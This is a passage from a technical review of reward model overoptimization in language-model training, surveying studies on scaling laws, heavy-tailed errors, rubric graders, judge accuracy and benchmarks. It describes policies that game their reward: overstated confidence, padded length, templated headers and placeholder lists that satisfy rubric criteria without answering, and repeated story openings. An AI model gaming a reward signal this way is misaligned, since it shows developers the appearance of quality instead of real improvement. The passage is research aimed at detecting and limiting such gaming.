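Reward models may favor answers that state high confidence partly because the format is unfamiliar, since preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores. The benchmark's labels mark which answer is better, not which answers are correct, so some of the worse answers may be correct and deserve high confidence. Even so, a policy trained with these reward models could earn more reward by sounding certain without improving its answers. Leng and colleagues found that policies trained with human feedback stated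 high confidence more often than the models they started from.

Researchers retrained a reward model on extra pairs that favored high confidence for good answers and low confidence for bad ones. On grade-school math problems, a policy trained with the new reward model had an expected calibration error (ECE) 6.4 points lower than one trained with the standard method, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. This ECE measures how well the policy's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the reward model's preference probabilities became more reliable.

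## How optimization finds the reward model's errors

When text changes for a reason other than optimization, such as a new topic, a reward model overrates some of the new responses and underrates others, and the errors may largely cancel. But optimization favors the highest-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The selected responses therefore tend to be overrated, even if the reward model has no bias on average.

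### Picking the highest score

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a reward model's score equals quality plus independent noise with the same distribution. This reward model picks the better of two random responses 75% of the time, close to the 78% that the best LitBench model reached on human-written stories. If a developer samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, its average score is 2.5, but its average quality is only 1.25. With 1,000 samples, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3.

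Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal noise. When quality and noise both average zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

In this example, half of every gain in score is noise. But quality still rises with the score, so more selection never makes the text worse.

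Rare, large errors can make the result worse. Suppose the scores are perfect except for 1 response in 1,000, which has a quality of −3 and outscores everything else. The chance that at least one such response appears among n samples is $1 - 0.999^n$, and whenever one appears, the developer picks it.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of picking a bad response | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
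| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | −0.7 |

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, as in all the earlier figures. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 adds only about 4 nats of divergence, but it makes a bad pick about 40 times as likely. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score would think the model was steadily improving.

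Reinforcement learning doesn't need 1,000 samples per prompt to find such an error, because once the policy samples an overscored response, the update makes that response more likely, and probably similar ones too. Agnihotri and Kapoor's 100-step math run sampled 25,600 answers, which would include about 26 examples of an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

### What human judges found

Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of summarization policies on the scores of one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asking people to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose. One policy in the series had a KL divergence of 250,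 compared with 14 for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy in their main results.

The evidence of damage is weaker at that more ordinary level. Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeler about which of two summaries from the same model was better.

| Both summaries from | Reward model agrees with labeler | Two labelers agree |
|---|---|---|
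| 1.3B supervised model | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B policy after RLHF | 62.3% | 60.4% |

The reward model agreed with labelers less often after RLHF, but labelers also agreed with each other less often. The policy's summaries had probably become harder to tell apart, although the 60.4% figure is a rough estimate, with a standard error of 5.9 points.

This comparison would also miss any error that affects all of a policy's summaries equally. For example, it couldn't show that optimization had made every summary a little too long. Such an error is plausible, because when people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. The trained policies did write longer summaries, but adjusting for length lowered labelers' preference for the 6.7B policy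 over the references by about 5 points, to roughly 65%, so most of its advantage remained.

Bai and colleagues split their preference pairs in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies on the scores of one reward model and used the other only for testing. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the test model did. Larger reward models were more robust.

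Comparing two reward models trained on separate halves of the data can't reveal an error they share. Both halves came from the same crowdworkers judging the same language models, so both reward models might overrate a fluent answer with subtle mistakes, and their scores would still agree. The scores therefore probably diverge only after the reward models have become unreliable.

Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare versions of their final policies from different points in training. The policies improved, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Some of this shortfall came from a difference in test conditions, not from optimization. The predictions were based on single responses added to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. When the researchers had the reward model score those conversations instead, a significant part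 of the shortfall disappeared.

Their clearest example of damage comes from an earlier stage of the project. Many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The policy's scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the upper tail of those in the preference data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. Crowdworkers had also picked the *more* harmful response at each turn, so the reward model learned what to avoid, but the harmlessness data gave it few examples of good ways to handle a harmful request.

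### How overoptimization scales

Judging many policies at many stages of training takes a huge number of human labels. In a synthetic set-up, Gao and colleagues replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against these proxies and tracked the gold score. Because all the responses came from a language model from the start, the experiment isolates the second gap, from an early policy's text to a later policy's.

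The gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and $R$ as the gain in gold score over the starting policy, the curves that fit best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ how quickly errors overtake it. For best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near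 the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

They interpret $\alpha$ partly in terms of the ordinary noise in the earlier example, which wastes some of the optimization. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to text outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model might keep rewarding length even when more length no longer helps.

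Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, so policies optimized against them could move further before quality fell. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ barely depended on the reward model's size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Four times as much data helped substantially, but four passes over the same data gave no improvement over one.

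A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. It worked like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Like Stiennon and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

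A synthetic gold evaluator can't show where people would disagree with it. It may also share errors with the proxies, since they all used the GPT-3 architecture. If the gold evaluator and a proxy both overrate the same kind of text, the measured decline understates the real one.

These models are several generations old, but later work has found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds it in methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Gao's reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ fit about as well as Gao's formula, so the exact formula is less certain than the overall shape.

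Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, response qualities are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a policy that uses $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

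where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the second term is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and provide no information about the rest. The best the policy can do is to find the top one among those $2M$. With $p = 1$, the limit set by the data is 4.5 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million. So 100 times as many labels raise the limit by only 21%, and they justify only about 4.6 more nats of optimization.

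This bound is probably too pessimistic, like the earlier ones that treat each response separately. But the square-root-of-logarithm pattern also explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. This suggests developers can't count on more data of the same kind to support much heavier optimization.

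### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty protects the policy from the reward model's worst errors only if reaching them requires a large KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the divergence required depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential function $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

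If the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. It does so by making extreme scores slightly less rare. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so a score above 1,000 has a chance of one in a million. Raising that chance to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score and produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the chance of a score above 100,000 from one in 10 billion to 0.01% also adds at least 10 points, but produces a divergence of only 0.001 nats. With a light-tailed distribution, where the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

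True quality hardly changes in the heavy-tailed case. At least 99% of the time, the policy writes what the starting policy would have written, and its extreme scores come from the reward model's error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, in which the score is arbitrarily high but quality is no better than the starting policy's.

They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Independence matters as much as light tails. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model looks unbiased. But extremely high scores come almost entirely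 from responses with quality between −1 and 1 that have large positive errors, so selecting ever higher scores can't raise average quality above 1.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The 7B model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The 7B model's scores for random strings were harder to classify. Samples of this size give little information about one-in-a-million errors, so the researchers also searched directly for text that the 7B model overrated. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

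This is moderate evidence that the reward models they tested had light-tailed errors, although a better search might find worse ones. But light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think that error and quality are probably dependent, meaning that features that inflate a response's score may also make the response worse. For example, padding does both if the reward model scores longer responses higher and readers dislike the extra length.

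The theorem shows that catastrophic policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues consider them more likely when the developer adjusts the penalty to hold KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The policy can then raise its score by making rare errors more extreme, without moving further from the starting policy. Bounding the score rules out the catastrophic case, since no error can then grow without limit, but it doesn't rule out ordinary overoptimization.

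### A recent case with rubrics

Rubric grading is a common form of bounded reward. Unlike a reward model trained on ranked pairs, a rubric grader is a general language model that checks a response against a list of criteria for that particular prompt, such as whether a medical answer mentions a warning sign. The reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as satisfied:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

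where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not. A developer can see which criteria produced a score. But the list may leave out something important, or the grader may accept a criterion that the response doesn't really meet.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how a policy exploits such a reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with about 30 criteria each, using GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers, with Claude serving as the gold evaluator. Claude cost about 20 times as much per token, too much to use for every training reward.

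Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. The researchers repeated the experiment with smaller policies and with science questions.

| Policy | Medical: peak gold score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak gold score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
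|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The selection effect probably inflates the peaks slightly too, since each is the best of about 30 noisy measurements. This might explain part of the 3-to-5-point declines on medical questions, but little of the 16-to-22-point declines on science questions.

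Almost all of the training grader's errors were criteria that it accepted and the gold evaluator rejected. At step 600 of the main run, it wrongly accepted 41.5% of the medical criteria and wrongly rejected 2.5%. For science, the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%. Some of this is ordinary leniency, which was there before the peak. But as Yang and colleagues point out, constant leniency can't make the gold score fall while the training score rises.

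The gold evaluator could also have become less accurate as the policy's style changed, and no people rated the answers. The responses make that explanation less likely, because late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response hit the length limit. Such a template can satisfy a criterion like "well-organized" on any prompt without answering the question.

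A further test supports this account. If the policy relies on shortcuts that earn points at every step, making those points unreliable should weaken the shortcuts. When the researchers randomly ignored about half the criteria at each step, the 8B policy's peak scores changed little, but its later average rose from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Almost all of these results come from single training runs, so the smaller gain on medicine is only suggestive.

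### Errors that do little harm

Optimization doesn't exploit every error. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study which ones affect *policy gradient* training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, each response has a *logit*, a number that determines its probability, and training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\,\big]$$

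where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. A response gains only if it scores above average, and it gains slowly if it is rare.

So training can favor a mediocre response over an excellent one for a long time. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.82. The mediocre response's logit then grows 89 times as fast as the best one's, and the policy gets stuck on the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 as well, only the best response would be above average, so the error would help by moving the policy straight to the best response.

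| Error | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response gets the highest score | The policy moves toward it |
| A common bad response gets a middling score | The policy may get stuck on it |
| A response gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Little, unless it is the best response |
| A very rare response gets the wrong score | Little, if training is short enough |
| A common, mediocre response gets too low a score | Progress may speed up |

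Whether a rare error ruins the result depends on how rare it is and how long the search lasts, so the fourth row does not contradict the best-of-n example, where a rare error did ruin it. A run that draws 25,600 responses has only a 2.5% chance of seeing a particular one-in-a-million response, but it will almost certainly see a one-in-a-thousand response. In the theorem by Shang and colleagues, the probability below which an error is safely rare shrinks exponentially with training time. The example by Dandapanthula and colleagues, in which rare bad responses took over, describes the policy that training under a KL penalty would reach, however long that took.

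The theory also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a neural network, but Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, giving half the reward for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct responses let it learn both. In other cases the partial reward worked better, so a common mediocre response doesn't always keep the policy from learning a better one.

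Their results suggest that a test of a reward model should ignore mistakes the policy is unlikely to act on. The researchers tried this by not counting a wrong ranking as an error when the worse response still scored below the policy's average. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

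## Whether accuracy on a fixed test set predicts reliability in training

Training a policy against every candidate reward model would take a lot of compute, so developers usually compare the candidates on a fixed set of labeled pairs and choose the most accurate one. Raychev and colleagues tested this method on short stories in an October 2026 study and found that policies trained against the more accurate reward models were usually worse.

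### Judges that reason first and judges that answer directly

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on 21,000 LitBench pairs to serve as their *gold judge*. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 21,800 more pairs of human-written stories and trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

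They trained two judges at each size. A *direct* judge outputs only "A" or "B" and was trained to imitate the gold judge's verdicts. A *reasoning* judge writes its reasoning before the verdict and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. On held-out human-written pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did at every size. The reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters reached 83.2% agreement, up from 60.0% before training.

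The researchers then used each judge to train policies through *online DPO*. At every step, the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO made the chosen story more likely. The gold judge was not used for training, but every 10 steps it compared stories from the different policies. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

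The table shows how far the policy trained by the direct judge was ahead of the one trained by the reasoning judge, with each policy at its peak.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with direct judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
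| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Direct judges trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings. Their average lead of 126 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 67%. Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by direct judges.

The eight settings provide weaker evidence than eight independent experiments would, because half of them use the same two 4B judges and each result comes from a single training run. The intervals cover only noise in the comparisons, not variation between training runs. Ratings also fluctuate during training, so a policy's highest rating can be partly luck. In a related experiment, two policies' ratings moved by 76 and 128 points within 10 steps. Averaging each policy's five best ratings reduces this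 problem, and direct judges still lead in seven settings, by 107 points on average.

That related experiment also contains a clear case of overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4B policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501.

More training can make a judge more accurate without improving the policy trained with it. The researchers saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy was 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the stronger policy. This difference too could be chance, but the extra 3 points of accuracy did not visibly improve the policy.

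Large differences in accuracy did matter. Fine-tuning a 4B direct judge on the gold labels raised the peak rating of the policy trained with it from 476 to 961, and fine-tuning the reasoning judge raised its policy's peak from 542 to 803. Policies trained with larger judges were usually better too, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

Two judges with the same accuracy can affect training differently because their errors fall on different pairs. In this experiment, the judge read each pair of stories in both orders, and the trainer dropped the pair if the two verdicts contradicted each other. Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict in 20% of readings. If the first errs only because it sometimes favors whichever story comes first, it contradicts itself on 40% of pairs. The trainer drops those pairs, and all the remaining labels are correct. If the second errs only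 by preferring the worse story in both orders, the trainer keeps every pair and 20% of the labels are wrong.

Wrong labels also differ in how much they change the policy. Raychev and colleagues show that flipping a label in DPO changes the gradient by $\beta\nabla\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two stories' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model. The size of this term varies from pair to pair, so an average error rate is a poor predictor of the total effect.

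None of this explains why direct judges did better. The two kinds of judge differ in how they learned as well as whether they reason, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself is harmful.

### The gold judge faces the same shift

The main result also depends on a gold judge trained only on human-written stories. Its 79% agreement with Reddit votes doesn't show how well it judges a language model's stories, and is even weaker evidence of how well it judges stories the model writes after hundreds of training steps. Both limits also apply to the smaller judges.

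The gold judge is also a direct judge, built on the same Qwen3 family as the smaller ones. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on their original model's preferences when the text is unfamiliar. If so, the direct judges might have done well partly because they share those preferences with the gold judge. The shared format gave them no advantage on human-written stories, where the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often. The researchers propose comparing the gold judge with the original Qwen3-32B on human stories and on early and late policy stories, but haven't done this yet.

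A different judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, compared 80 pairs of stories from the policies at their peaks. It preferred the direct judge's policy in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. Those 42 were 17 of the 40 pairs with 4B judges and 25 of the 40 with 14B judges.

The researchers call this result inconclusive, and it does leave open which kind of judge trains better policies. But it is hard to reconcile with the gold judge's ratings, which imply win rates of about 68% with 4B judges and 82% with 14B judges, or roughly 60 wins out of 80 overall. Selection probably explains some of the shortfall, because the researchers used the gold judge's own ratings to choose each policy's peak. The second judge also used different instructions and belongs to the same model family, so it isn't a substitute for human readers.

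The stories also give reason to doubt that accuracy on a fixed test set predicts reliability in training. With a 4B policy and a 4B direct judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak shared the same opening line. They also repeated lines more often than stories from the matching reasoning-judge policy. A judge that reads one pair at a time can't detect that a policy opens nearly every story the same way. During training, both stories in a pair come from the same policy, so a shared opening doesn't favor either one.

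### How far apart the scores are

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor teacher if it gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the current policy's responses to a prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\,\big)^2\Big]$$

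Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three responses. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the responses correctly, so they are equally accurate. But policy gradient training depends on how far each score is from the average, and those distances are 50 times smaller for the second reward model. In the simplest model of training, the policy then takes 50 times as long to make the same progress.

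Razin and colleagues prove that the problem also affects real language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$. The variances in the example differ by a factor of 2,500, so this minimum time differs by a factor of about 14.

Multiplying the second reward model's scores by 50 would fix the low variance in the example, so the researchers put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if most of its score range reflects differences that rarely occur among the policy's responses, such as that between fluent text and gibberish.

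The main experiment used ArmoRM as the gold evaluator and to label all the preference pairs. It compared five reward models trained on different mixtures of responses from UltraFeedback and from Pythia-2.8B, the policy to be trained. It also included a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance, made by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Reward variance |
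|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| ArmoRM itself | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The squeezed version raised the gold score much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training with a learned reward model beat training with ArmoRM itself. This advantage disappeared with longer training because the gold score leveled off sooner under a learned reward model and sometimes fell.

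After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score, while accuracy on UltraFeedback had a correlation of −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, and the negative correlation for accuracy is partly due to the researchers including one that they designed to be accurate and slow. They note that the relationship can differ with other reward models.

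The table also shows how a fixed test set can favor the wrong reward model. Of the five, the reward model trained on none of the policy's responses has the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback and the lowest on the responses it will have to score. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimization. All the responses here came from language models, so the drop from 76.2% to 58.7% doesn't involve human-written text.

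High variance isn't enough either. Another experiment compared four public reward models. Training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the gold score didn't rise as much because the model was too inaccurate. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy being trained.

Variance matters less for best-of-n, because a reward model that always ranks responses correctly gives the best response the top score, however small its lead. The researchers report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, even though it divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation.

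### What reward model benchmarks contain

Public benchmarks are the fixed test sets that developers use most. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would get 25%. These prompts test factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety and staying on topic. In a sixth group, called "ties", each prompt has several equally good answers, and the reward model should not strongly prefer one of them.

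*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses. One part measures how well a reward model agrees with human preferences, and the other tests whether it can identify correct answers.

In an overoptimization test, the developer optimizes a policy against the reward model instead of using a fixed set of responses. A separate gold evaluator scores the policy's outputs, and the developer records how far that score rises and when it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test with a synthetic gold evaluator.

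| Test | What it measures | Who wrote the text | Relation to training results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Picking the correct answer out of four | 20 language models and some people | Strong for best-of-n, weak for PPO |
| PPE | Agreement with people's preferences and with correct answers | Language models | Makers checked it against policies trained with DPO |
| Overoptimization test | Gold score as optimization increases | The policy being optimized | Measures one result directly, which may not hold for other policies |

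These tests include almost no human-written responses, so they wouldn't show whether a reward model trained on human writing has particular trouble with model-written text. A fixed benchmark also can't include the responses that a policy will write after being optimized against the reward model being tested. Many of the wrong answers in RewardBench 2 contain planted mistakes. For example, the researchers told language models to include subtle factual errors, or had them answer a slightly altered question. A policy in training may make quite different errors.

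### How well benchmark scores have predicted training

Reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 predict their best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each question in seven sets of tasks, then selected the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selected answers was 0.87.

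The relationship was much weaker for PPO. The researchers trained a policy with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about equally well. As in the story experiment, only large differences in accuracy predicted different results.

Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved the policy. They had either started from a different model than the policy or been trained on different prompts. Some of them failed even though they and the policy were separately fine-tuned versions of the same Llama base model. Other benchmarks also showed a contrast between best-of-n and PPO.

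Best-of-n is probably easier to predict because it uses only the order of the scores and, with 16 samples, doesn't move far from ordinary text.

Shang and colleagues compared reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 with their accuracy on the training prompts. They trained each of four policies with 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the gold evaluator, and found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was substantially less predictive than accuracy on the training prompts. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of accuracy and the gain in gold score, calculated from their published results. A value of 1 means that more accurate reward models always produced better policies, and −1 means that they always produced worse ones.

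| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.18 |

RewardBench 2 accuracy is the worse predictor for every policy, but accuracy on the training prompts isn't useful either, because its average correlation is close to zero. With only 13 reward models, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.3 in either direction, so only the −0.89 correlation is clearly different from zero. The responses to the training prompts came from UltraFeedback, so neither column measures accuracy on the policy's own text.

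Short training runs might explain why some inaccurate reward models did well. RM-Gemma-2B scored 39% on this version of RewardBench 2, the lowest of the 13, but it produced the second-largest gain for two of the four policies. It is also the high-variance reward model in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. A high-variance reward model can produce fast early progress, and two passes over the prompts may be too few for its errors to offset that progress.

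The same reward model can improve one policy and harm another, and a fixed accuracy figure cannot capture that difference. One small reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, was 82.8% accurate on the training prompts. It raised the OLMo policy's gold score by 0.28 points, the largest gain from any of the 13 reward models. But it lowered the smaller Llama policy's gold score by 1.95 points, although the other 12 reward models all raised it. An overoptimization test on the OLMo policy alone would have missed the problem, so developers need to run such tests on the policy they plan to train.

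A benchmark can stop predicting training results as reward models improve. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. It tests how well reward models follow individual preferences, so its advantage may not extend to general training.

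### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

When a generative judge explains its verdicts, the explanations can be tested as well as the verdicts. In *R-Align* (2026), Lai, Huang and colleagues compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within 1 point of each other on three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

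The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro check whether each judge's reasons matched a reference explanation. In one example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers the kind reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained with such a judge could earn reward by adding bullet points to unkind replies. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

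Across seven judges, ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly with the trained policies' average performance (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). The correlation rose to 0.92 to 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if the reasons also matched.

Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. In Lai and colleagues' results for the other six judges, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 when the reasons also have to match, so checking reasons still helps, but much less. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, so the check partly measures how closely a judge's reasoning resembles Gemini's. The reasons a judge writes may also differ from what determined its verdict.

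Training a judge only on its verdicts can make its reasons worse. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%. They then trained a judge that was rewarded only if its reasons matched too. A policy trained with that judge averaged 61.7 on their tests, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the verdict-only judge. The reasoning judges in the story experiment were also trained only on verdicts. Raychev and colleagues suggest that those judges' reasoning may have fit the human-written training pairs without staying reliable on the policy's stories, but they did not test this.

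## Signals of shift that need no new labels

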